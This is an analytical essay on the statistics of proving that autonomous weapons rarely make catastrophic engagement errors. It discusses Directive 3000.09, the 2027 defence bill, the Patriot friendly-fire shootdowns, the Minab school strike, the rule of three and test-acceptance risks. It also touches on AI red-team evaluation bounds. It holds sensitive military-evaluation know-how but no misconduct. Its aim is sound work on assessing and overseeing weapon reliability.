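# The statistical limits of showing that autonomous weapons rarely make catastrophic errors

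## What has to be shown before an autonomous weapon is fielded

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, governs how the US military develops and uses autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A missile that steers itself onto a tank that a soldier has chosen is only semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its steering. If the soldier instead launches it at whatever tanks of a certain model it can find in a valley, it is autonomous, because the soldier has specified a class of target rather than a particular tank or group of tanks. A weapon that can select and engage targets on its own is still autonomous if a supervisor can stop it.

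Autonomous weapons have been in service for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US Navy ships, has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without anyone pressing a trigger, because a missile flying just above the waves may leave the crew only seconds to react. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. It homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars, and no operator chooses which radar it attacks.

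Both work against a narrow class of targets by fairly simple rules. More ambitious designs are being developed, but according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), no military has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal and then plan a route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target and choose how to strike it, all on its own. The paper judges Russia's V2U drone to be the closest. Software that recognises targets automatically is already routine in Ukraine.

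### Working usually, and failing disastrously almost never

Before a military fields a weapon (makes it available for real operations), somebody has to show that it is fit to use. Test and evaluation means running the system and judging the results. Engineers first do developmental testing to find out whether the design meets its technical requirements. Ordinary military users then try the weapon in operational testing, under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange.

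Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is fit for its intended use. A target recogniser might pass verification by correctly sorting every kind of vehicle in its specification, but still be useless in a town full of vehicles that the specification's writers didn't anticipate.

All this activity can support two different claims, and it gives much better support to the first, which is that the weapon usually works. Suppose a loitering munition hits its target in 18 of 20 test firings. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%. The range is wide, but a commander can plan with it, and another 20 firings would narrow it noticeably.

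The second claim is that the weapon will very rarely make a catastrophic engagement error, meaning a use of force against something it should not have engaged, with consequences in the most serious class defined for the system. Examples would be shooting down a friendly aircraft or striking a school. A good hit rate is not evidence for this claim, and a change that improves the hit rate can make these errors more likely. If engineers make a weapon readier to fire on a doubtful radar return, it will probably hit more enemies and also more things it should not hit. Test firings may provide no evidence about these errors if the target was the only object on the range.

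The second claim depends on the failure rate, which is the probability of a catastrophic engagement error each time one could occur. Testers cannot observe this rate directly. They have to infer it from trials, each of which either ends in such an error or does not.

Suppose testers run 20 trials and see no catastrophic error. The failure rate may still be well above zero, because a fairly unreliable weapon can get through 20 trials by luck. From the results, the testers can compute an upper confidence bound, a ceiling on the failure rate at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. For 20 trials with no catastrophic error, the bound is about 14%. A weapon that fails 14% of the time succeeds 86% of the time, so its chance of getting through all 20 trials is 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 5%. A weapon with a higher failure rate would have an even smaller chance, so the 95% convention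 treats rates above 14% as ruled out, while any lower rate remains possible.

Twenty trials without an error do little to distinguish a weapon that fails once in 100 opportunities from one that fails once in 10,000. The first has about an 82% chance of passing all 20, and the second has about a 99.8% chance. Yet over 10,000 opportunities in a war, the first would commit about 100 catastrophic errors and the second about one. Testers need more error-free trials to rule out lower error rates, roughly ten times as many for a rate one-tenth as high.

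The 95% means that if a great many test programmes computed their ceilings this way, at least 95% of them would get a ceiling at or above their own weapon's true failure rate. It does not mean that this particular weapon has a 95% chance of having a failure rate under 14%, which could only be claimed with some prior view of how good such weapons tend to be. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the situations the weapon will meet in use. The second assumption is doubtful in war, because the enemy helps determine those situations.

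### What US rules require

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new version, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that it prohibits no particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Whether a weapon can be fielded therefore depends largely on the evidence the directive requires for it.

Department of Defense policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing. Together with training and doctrine, these measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They must also provide sufficient confidence that it will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander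 intended, or else break off or seek further input from the operator, and that it is robust enough "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures".

The requirement to minimize failures is stricter than it sounds because the directive's glossary defines "failure" broadly. Possible causes include jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures, as well as coding errors and human mistakes. If an enemy tricks a weapon into attacking a bus, the weapon has failed, and its developer cannot dismiss the event as the enemy's doing. The definition of "minimize" makes the requirement looser, since the probability and consequences of unintended engagements need only be reduced to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A weapon is therefore not expected to achieve the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything. That seems reasonable, since a gun that never fires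 cannot stop a missile, but the definition doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate, confidence level or minimum number of trials. It does tell the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. It also requires the standard of testing for individual weapons to be "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". Presumably a weapon that could bring down an airliner needs stronger evidence than one that could at worst sink an empty boat, but the directive leaves officials to decide how much stronger.

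There is some justification for leaving out a number. The directive covers ship guns, homing missiles and armed drones, and a single figure would be far too strict for some of them and far too lax for others. Confidence also doesn't have to come from trials alone. An official might reasonably give weight to a design that cannot fire outside a fixed area, or to a trained crew standing by. But a standard without a number is very hard to fail. Two officials could look at the same 20 clean trials and disagree about whether they provide sufficient confidence, and nothing in the directive would show either official to be wrong.

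Much therefore depends on who makes the judgement. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. In the first round, the officials must verify that plans exist to establish the weapon's reliability to a sufficient standard under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The wording on reliability in the second round is, if anything, weaker. The tests must "assess" reliability, but they must "have demonstrated" that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. The drafters evidently expected some faults to appear only in service.

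The department exempts a weapon from this review if it defends crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack, an operator supervises it, and it fires on materiel targets, such as missiles, and not on people. Phalanx appears to qualify, while a munition like Harpy would not. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The testing rules still apply to exempt weapons.

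An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later differ substantially from those the officials approved, and the armed services must watch for changes that call for more testing. This rule is sensible because evidence about a weapon is evidence about a particular version of it, used in particular conditions.

### The overdue revision and the 2027 defence bill

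On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline or not released the new version, and either way no public text shows whether the revision changes the rules on testing.

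The public argument about the revision has been largely about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means as a critical gap. CSIS wants the term to cover both the drones and the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs whole groups of drones. That would matter a great deal to testers, because software that coordinates thousands of drones can fail in ways that would not show up in the fairly well-defined task of testing one drone on a range.

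CSIS also argues that the United States should start experimenting with autonomy now, in its own training exercises, because Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine and "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". The argument has some merit, and exercises would at least produce trials. How much could be learned about rare errors from those trials depends on how many there are and how closely they resemble war.

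NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the existing directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive has no detailed protocols, but it does require testers to confirm that a weapon's AI is robust "according to design requirements" and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. The robustness requirement is only as demanding as the design requirements.

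Congress may put some of the policy into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy and authorises most military spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into statute and specify criteria for verification, validation and testing. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would have to ensure that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries" and are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures".

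Those phrases come almost word for word from the directive, so testers would learn nothing new from them about how much evidence to gather. Putting them in a statute would change their legal standing, because only Congress could then amend them, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, as it is now under orders to do. None of the testing criteria in the Association's account is numerical.

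The draft's proposed incident repository is a newer idea. It would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which are events that could have become catastrophic engagement errors but that someone stopped or that happened to do no harm. Such events are more common than disasters, so they may reveal a problem sooner. Another provision would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their target selection. This could be just as useful, because the records could show how many engagements took place, and ten incidents in 100 engagements is a far higher rate than ten in 100,000.

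None of this is law yet. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that the House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before for the same reason. In mid-September the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, expected the two chambers to begin negotiating a joint text, with the Senate possibly relying on the committee's draft alone (POGO, 2026). No agreed text appears to have emerged by early December 2026, and the provisions on autonomous weapons could still be changed or removed.

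Even if the rules survive intact, an official deciding whether to approve a weapon for fielding will have the same difficulty as before. They require confidence that the weapon will hardly ever make a catastrophic error, against an enemy who is trying to cause one, and leave the official to decide when the evidence is enough. How many trials, and of what kind, would justify that confidence?

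## Defining a catastrophic engagement error and counting the opportunities for one

The failure rate is the number of catastrophic engagement errors divided by the number of opportunities to commit one. Testers have to decide what counts as an error and what counts as an opportunity before they can work out how many trials they need. Those decisions can change the rate by a factor of hundreds of thousands without any change in the weapon.

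### What counts as an error

The most obvious error is attacking the wrong target, as when an air-defence system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. A weapon can also do terrible harm when it attacks the right target. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to hunt enemy tanks for 24 hours over 100 square miles. If it finds a tank in an open field, it will probably hurt no civilians, but it might instead find the tank driving through a town. The law professor Charles Trumbull uses a similar example in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), because the law of armed conflict forbids an attack when the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

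The law judges a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time, so unforeseen harm to civilians is not always unlawful. Testers who count only unlawful harm will need a legal opinion on each event, and they will leave out some events that most people would call disasters.

A weapon can also fire outside the area or time that its commander allowed. A possible case is from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. *Kirana Hills Strike* (Sharma, 2026) reported that India's former chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, said an Indian loitering munition may have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by accident. It had run out of fuel while searching for radars near Sargodha. NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* identified the munition as probably an Israeli-designed Harop, a later relative of the Harpy. It is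 unclear whether the munition was choosing its own targets at the time.

Kirana Hills also illustrates the danger of an engagement that escalates a conflict. The physical damage might be slight, but a government whose nuclear site has been hit could conclude that an attack on its arsenal has begun. This harm depends on what the other side believes and does next, so testers cannot observe it on a test range. Probably the best they can do is list objects that would be dangerous to attack, such as nuclear sites and early-warning radars, and count any attack on one of them as an error.

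These categories overlap, so a careless analyst would count Kirana Hills twice. It seems better to record each event once and note every category that applies. The definition of a catastrophic engagement error can cover all of the categories, provided that "something it should not have engaged" depends on the place and time as well as the kind of object. For example, a tank beside a crowded market may not be a proper target, even though tanks normally are.

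### Counting decisions or counting consequences

Trumbull also imagines a drone that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. The error rate for school buses looks intolerable by day. The buses are probably empty at night, so a commander who flies the drone only then greatly reduces the danger to children.

Whether the night flights reduce the error rate depends on the definition. If testers count wrong decisions, the rate is still one bus in ten, because the drone is as bad as ever at recognising buses. If they count consequences, the rate falls close to zero. The two counts are related by a simple product:

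rate of catastrophic errors = rate of wrong decisions × share of wrong decisions that end in catastrophe

For example, if a weapon makes 20 wrong decisions in 10,000 engagements and one in ten of those ends in catastrophe, it has a decision error rate of 1 in 500 and a catastrophic error rate of 1 in 5,000. (The product leaves out catastrophes that follow from sound decisions, such as a strike on a tank with a family sheltering unseen behind it.)

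Counting wrong decisions gives testers evidence sooner because, like near misses, they show up before catastrophes do. Testers can also observe them safely on a range, using a weapon without a warhead. But to calculate the rate of catastrophes, testers must also estimate the share of wrong decisions that end in one. That share depends on who happens to be nearby, which a test range cannot reproduce. Counting consequences avoids this estimate and matches what people fear, but it leaves out wrong decisions that only by luck did not end in catastrophe.

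The definition also needs a rule for severity, because a strike that kills one pilot and a strike that kills 150 civilians each count as one event in the numerator. Most people would regard the two very differently. To reflect that difference, a programme has to set separate limits for them or count deaths instead of events.

### Whose error was Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. By either count, the strike was a catastrophic attack on the wrong target and belongs in the numerator whether one counts decisions or consequences, but it is hard to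 decide what failed.

The US military planned its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior officials said the system helped identify priority targets and choose weapons for them. People still approved the targets, so the system was not an autonomous weapon as the directive defines one. But an autonomous weapon would depend on the same sort of intelligence and could make the same mistake even if its target recogniser worked perfectly.

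The intelligence was years out of date. Planners believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target, which would put the fault in the data rather than in the reviewers' judgment.

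However, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* later reported that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site years earlier, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because the military's intelligence systems did not exchange data. One could call a missing connection between two databases a software fault, a procurement failure or an oversight by whoever should have checked both. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The target-development platform carried these alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, this part of the software worked, and officials overrode its warnings.

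The role of AI is also in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that ordinary human error probably had. By September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) was reporting that Pentagon investigators had found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the error, along with the old intelligence. Outlook India also reported that Palantir denies fault, saying there is no evidence that its software was to blame. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

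Even if Palantir is right, the strike was a catastrophic error by the system as a whole. The number of errors depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is the missile, there was no error, because the missile apparently hit the place its operators had chosen. If it is Maven, the count depends on whether displaying an old record with a warning attached is a failure. If it is the whole chain from satellite image to launch, there was one catastrophic error, and a commander who wants to know how often the next campaign will hit a school needs this last count. Directive 3000.09 also supports counting over the whole chain, since its definition of failure includes human mistakes.

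One weakness of a rate for the whole chain is that it can change when the software does not. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that listed drastic cuts to civilian-protection teams among the causes of the strike. If that is correct, a failure rate measured before the cuts would have been too low for the organisation as it was when it went to war.

### Choosing the exposure unit

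The denominator is a number of exposure units, meaning opportunities for an error. Each trial is one observed exposure unit, so the choice of unit also determines how many trials a test contains. If a drone flies for an hour over a busy road and examines 500 vehicles without firing, the testers have observed one sortie, one hour armed, 500 objects tracked and no engagements. (They should not treat the 500 as independent evidence, because one piece of software is likely to repeat its mistakes.)

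Engagements are easy to count, since each one uses ammunition and somebody usually records it, but counting them leaves out the times the weapon correctly held its fire. Counting tracked objects includes those times and probably comes closest to counting real opportunities for mistaken identity, but someone has to decide whether an aircraft in view for ten minutes is one object or 600 separate looks. Counting armed hours suits a weapon that waits for targets, such as a ship's gun, but it treats an hour beside an airport as equal to an hour in mid-ocean. Counting sorties suits aircraft but has the same fault. Governments care most about whole campaigns, but there are far too few of them to measure a rate.

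Trumbull's drone shows how much the mix of objects matters. If it patrols an area with 100 armoured vehicles and no buses, it attacks 99 vehicles and makes no mistakes of this kind. In an area with ten armoured vehicles and 200 buses, it attacks about ten vehicles and 20 buses, so two-thirds of its engagements are catastrophic errors, at least by day. Its error rate per engagement goes from zero to 67% because the traffic is different, even though its error rate per bus is the same in both places.

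### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best real example is Patriot, a US air-defence system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so it meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, published a summary of its inquiry that contains most of the numbers needed to calculate an error rate. It listed three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot, but in one of them a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the aircraft's crew mistook for an enemy system. Only the other two count as Patriot errors, so the numerator is two.

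The two shootdowns were different kinds of mistake. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both from the viewpoint of an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of the Patriot system. The Tornado shootdown was a plain case of mistaken identity. Patriot classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and the rules then in force allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence.

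The F-18 case began when electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar. By then commanders were keeping launchers on standby as a precaution after the first shootdown. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered them to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which found no ballistic missile and picked up the F-18. If one counts decisions, the error was complete when the launcher fired. It would have been just as bad with no aircraft in the area, though a count of consequences would then have recorded no error. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, which a count of consequences would leave out.

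For the denominator, the Defense Science Board gave 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units (a fire unit is a battery with its radar and launchers), and put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". If every unit could have observed every flight once, the total would be 41,000 × 60, or 2.46 million. Elsewhere the summary gives up to 40 American fire units and 22 allied ones, or up to 62 in all, but the difference is too small to matter. Patriot also engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, which with the two aircraft makes 11 engagements.

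The same two errors therefore give all of these rates:

| Exposure unit | Number in the 2003 campaign | Rate of friendly shootdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One possible observation of a friendly flight by a fire unit | about 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| One fire unit deployed for one hour | about 43,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| One coalition flight | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| One fire unit deployed for the whole campaign | 60 | 1 in 30 |
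| One engagement | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| One campaign | 1 | 2 per campaign |

From this record, a manufacturer could truthfully claim an error rate of less than one in a million, and a critic could truthfully claim that nearly one in five of the things Patriot shot at was a friendly aircraft.

Some of these denominators are less reliable than others. The 2.46 million counts possible encounters, not aircraft that a radar actually saw, and many flights must have passed nowhere near most of the batteries. If the average flight came within view of only six fire units, the rate would be about 1 in 120,000. But Patriot may have classified a single aircraft several times as it flew past, which would lower the rate. The "one in a million" figure is therefore useful only for its order of magnitude, and even that may be wrong.

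Two shootdowns are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If luck alone decided how many occurred, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number in such a campaign would run from about 0.24 to 7.2. The hourly rate also assumes that all 60 units could fire throughout the 30 days, but the launchers went to standby after the first shootdown, and Hawley recounts that after the second the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. The units were armed for fewer hours than they were deployed, so the rate per armed hour must have been higher than 1 in 22,000.

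The rate per engagement has a different defect, which is that it depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. Let F be the number of chances to engage a friend by mistake and f the probability of doing so each time. Let E be the number of enemy missiles and h the probability of engaging each one. Then

share of engagements that are errors = Ff / (Ff + Eh)

For Patriot in 2003, Ff was 2 and Eh was 9, which gives 2 in 11. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have given 2 in 92, or about 2%, even though Patriot would have been no better at recognising friendly aircraft. The share was so high because friends outnumbered enemies by 4,000 to 1, according to the Defense Science Board, whose own figures give about 4,600 to 1.

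With a good exposure unit, twice as many units would mean about twice as many errors. Friendly flights within range of a battery seem right for the Tornado case. They are less convincing for the F-18, where the number of radars operating close together may have mattered as much. No single unit is likely to suit every way a weapon can fail. Any comparison between two weapons, or between a weapon and a human crew, has to use the same unit for both.

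### From a small rate to several disasters

Multiplying a rate by the number of old units in each new one converts it to the new unit. If 60 fire units could observe each flight, a rate of 1 in 1.23 million per observation becomes 1 in 20,500 per flight. The multiplier depends on the war rather than the weapon, so a conversion that was right for Iraq in 2003 may be badly wrong elsewhere.

The expected number of errors in a war is the error rate per exposure unit multiplied by the number of exposure units in that war. If 2,000 armed drones each examine 50 objects a day for 100 days, they examine 10 million objects in total. At one catastrophic error per million objects, the expected number is ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least five is about 97%, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. A 95% chance of no catastrophic errors during the war would require a rate of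 about one per 200 million objects.

Recent campaigns show that exposure units can number in the thousands. According to O'Connor, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If one target in 10,000 were a mistake on the scale of Minab, the expected number of such mistakes over 13,000 targets would be 1.3, with a 73% chance of at least one and a 37% chance of two or more. This rate is only an illustration, and estimating the real one would require investigating the other strikes as well. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries that do not assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot know whether their tools are making things better or worse.

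If all the drones run the same software, their errors will tend to cluster because they share causes. The expected number remains ten, but a war with no errors and a war with 50 both become more likely.

### Numerical targets for other weapon hazards

Although the directive gives no number, the US military has set numerical limits for other weapon hazards. The strictest limits are for accidental nuclear detonation. Criteria that the Pentagon official Carl Walske issued in 1968 allow a probability of at most one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime under normal conditions. In an accident, such as a fire or an aircraft crash, the limit is one in a million per weapon per accident. At the first limit, a stockpile of 4,000 weapons would have an expected 0.000004 accidental detonations over the weapons' lifetimes.

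MIL-STD-1316 is the safety standard for fuzes, the devices that set off a munition's explosive. The probability that a fuze's safety system fails and lets the fuze arm or go off before the arming sequence is deliberately started must not exceed one in a million. The exposure unit is one fuze, from manufacture until the start of that sequence. An army with ten million fuzes could meet the standard and still expect up to ten failures.

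Engineers establish such figures largely by relying on independent safeguards, not by observing a billion warheads. A fuze needs at least two safeguards, and if each fails one time in 1,000, independently of the other, both fail together one time in a million. This method works well for a weapon that should do nothing until someone gives the order, but it transfers poorly to catastrophic engagement errors, because these happen after someone has armed the weapon and wants it to fire at something.

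MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, is broader. Edition E, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023, sorts hazards by severity and probability. Under its example figures, a hazard is "frequent" at a probability of 1 in 10 or more, "probable" down to 1 in 100, "occasional" down to 1 in 1,000, "remote" down to one in a million and "improbable" below that. A hazard that cannot occur is "eliminated". These probabilities usually cover the life of one item, although the standard also describes what each level means for a whole fleet. A single death makes a hazard "catastrophic", so the F-18 and Minab would fall into the same class.

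A sufficiently senior official can accept even a high risk, so these levels are not limits, but they still help in judging how good an error rate is. Each of the 2,000 imaginary drones examines 5,000 objects in its 100-day life. At one error per million objects, its lifetime probability of a catastrophic error is about 1 in 200, which is "occasional". The standard's matrix rates a catastrophic hazard at that level as a high risk, its worst category. A lifetime probability of one in a million per drone, at the border of "improbable", would require an error rate per object 5,000 times lower.

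The standard largely avoids using probabilities for software, because the chance that a single software function will fail is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Programmes instead grade software by the severity of the harm it could cause and by how much control it has, with autonomous control as the highest level. The grade determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. A programme can therefore comply fully without stating how often its weapon will attack the wrong target.

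## How many failure-free trials a given bound requires

A programme can calculate in advance how many trials it needs to support a claim about how often its weapon will attack the wrong target. If no trial ends in a catastrophic error, the number depends only on the failure rate the programme wants to rule out and the confidence level.

### The rule of three

Call the failure rate p. A weapon gets through one trial without a catastrophic error with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out a failure rate of p once this probability falls to 5%:

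(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 100, n is 298.1, so testers need 299 failure-free trials. Testers who have already completed n trials without a failure can solve the same formula for the upper confidence bound. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives this bound as 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n) for any confidence level c.

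A simpler formula is accurate enough for most purposes. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so n is about 3/p. The 95% upper confidence bound after n failure-free trials is therefore about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which the statistician James Hanley and the epidemiologist Abby Lippman-Hand made known to doctors in 1983. It slightly overstates the bound for short tests, giving 15% instead of 14% after 20 failure-free trials.

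The three is the average number of failures that a weapon with failure rate p would have in 3/p trials. The actual number varies by chance, and about one such weapon in 20 would have none, which is why a multiplier of 3 corresponds to 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the multiplier is 4.6.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
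| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Extra confidence is much cheaper than a lower limit. Going from 95% to 99% takes only about half as many trials again.

A short run of trials without a failure is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a policy that would let an AI agent act unattended after ten clean approvals, and calculates that ten trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate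 of 25.9%.

Some bounds require only a few hundred trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts for testing AI models, is large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. But a system that fails once in 10,000 trials has about a 95% chance of getting through 520 without a failure, and a 37% chance of getting through 10,000. Kaur recommends that developers report the bound, which is 1 in 174 for 520 failure-free trials, and not only that they saw no failures.

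Finding a fault by random testing takes just as many trials, because 3/p trials also give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, testers would need about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more episodes than the training took.

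To have a 95% chance of no catastrophic error in a war with N opportunities for one, a weapon needs a failure rate of at most about 0.051/N. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 divided by 0.051/N, or about 58N failure-free trials, which is 58 trials for every opportunity in the war. For the 2,000 imaginary drones that examine 10 million objects between them, the test would have to cover more than 580 million objects. Even showing only that the war would bring no more than one catastrophic error on average would take about 3N failure-free trials.

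### What a failure costs

If one of the trials does end in a catastrophic error, the weapon may still meet the limit, but the testers need more trials to show it. They now want the n at which a weapon exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of failing once or not at all:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no failures, and the second is the chance of exactly one. For small p, the solution is about 4.7/p trials. With two failures it is about 6.3/p, and with five it is about 10.5/p. So if the limit is 1 in 10,000, the first failure raises the required number of trials from about 30,000 to 47,400, and the second raises it to 63,000.

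If the money runs out after 30,000 trials with one failure, the upper confidence bound is about 1 in 6,300 instead of 1 in 10,000, which is a fairly modest loss. The repair is probably a bigger setback. Engineers will want to fix whatever caused the failure, and the repaired weapon is a new version, so strictly speaking its count starts again at zero. The programme will be reluctant to discard 29,999 good trials, but to keep them it needs some reason to think the repair introduced no new faults.

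### The risk of rejecting a good weapon

In reliability engineering, the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a weapon that is worse than the limit, and the producer's risk is the probability of rejecting one that is better. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational testing office, defines both but sets no default for either, so each programme has to justify its own choice.

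Testing at 95% confidence keeps the consumer's risk to at most 5% but does not cap the producer's risk. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 trials and the weapon must complete 30,000 trials without a failure. A weapon that fails once in 20,000 trials, half the limit, would fail 1.5 times on average during the test. Its chance of passing is e^(−1.5), or about 22%, so the test would reject nearly four in five such weapons. A weapon with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit would pass about 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a weapon would need a failure rate about 1/58 of the limit.

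Allowing some failures makes the test fairer to good weapons, but also longer. These are the figures for a limit of 1 in 10,000, with the consumer's risk held at 5%:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing if twice as good as the limit | Chance of passing if ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% | over 99% |
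| 10 | 170,000 | 77% | over 99% |

The same trade-off applies to ordinary breakdowns. In an example from DOT&E, with the consumer's risk at 10%, a test of 7,780 miles that allows one failure has a producer's risk of 58%. A test of 18,550 miles that allows five still has a producer's risk of 32%. (The figures fit a system that goes twice as far between failures as it has to.)

Programmes often accept less confidence than this about breakdowns. STAT T&E COE (2013), a report from a US centre for test statistics, gives the example of a hypothetical drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures. Its programme office tests it for 300 hours and allows at most one failure, so a pass gives 80% confidence that the drone meets the requirement. If the drone averaged 200 hours, as the programme hopes, it would have only about a 56% chance of passing.

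Allowing failures is harder to defend when each failure is a catastrophic engagement error. An official might well be reluctant to field a weapon that had twice tried to shoot down a friendly aircraft in testing, even if 63,000 trials showed that its failure rate was within the limit. But if a single failure ends the programme, most weapons with a failure rate half the limit will be rejected. Such a rule also gives testers a reason not to look too hard for failures.

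### Stopping early

The calculations so far assume that the testers fix the number of trials in advance. If they extend the test after seeing a failure, the consumer's risk rises. Suppose a team plans 30,000 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 47,400 trials in the hope of passing under the one-failure rule. A weapon exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the first time and about a 2.6% chance of failing then but passing after the extension, so the consumer's risk is about 7.6%, not 5%. Each further extension adds to the risk, and a team with unlimited time and money would be certain to pass such a weapon eventually.

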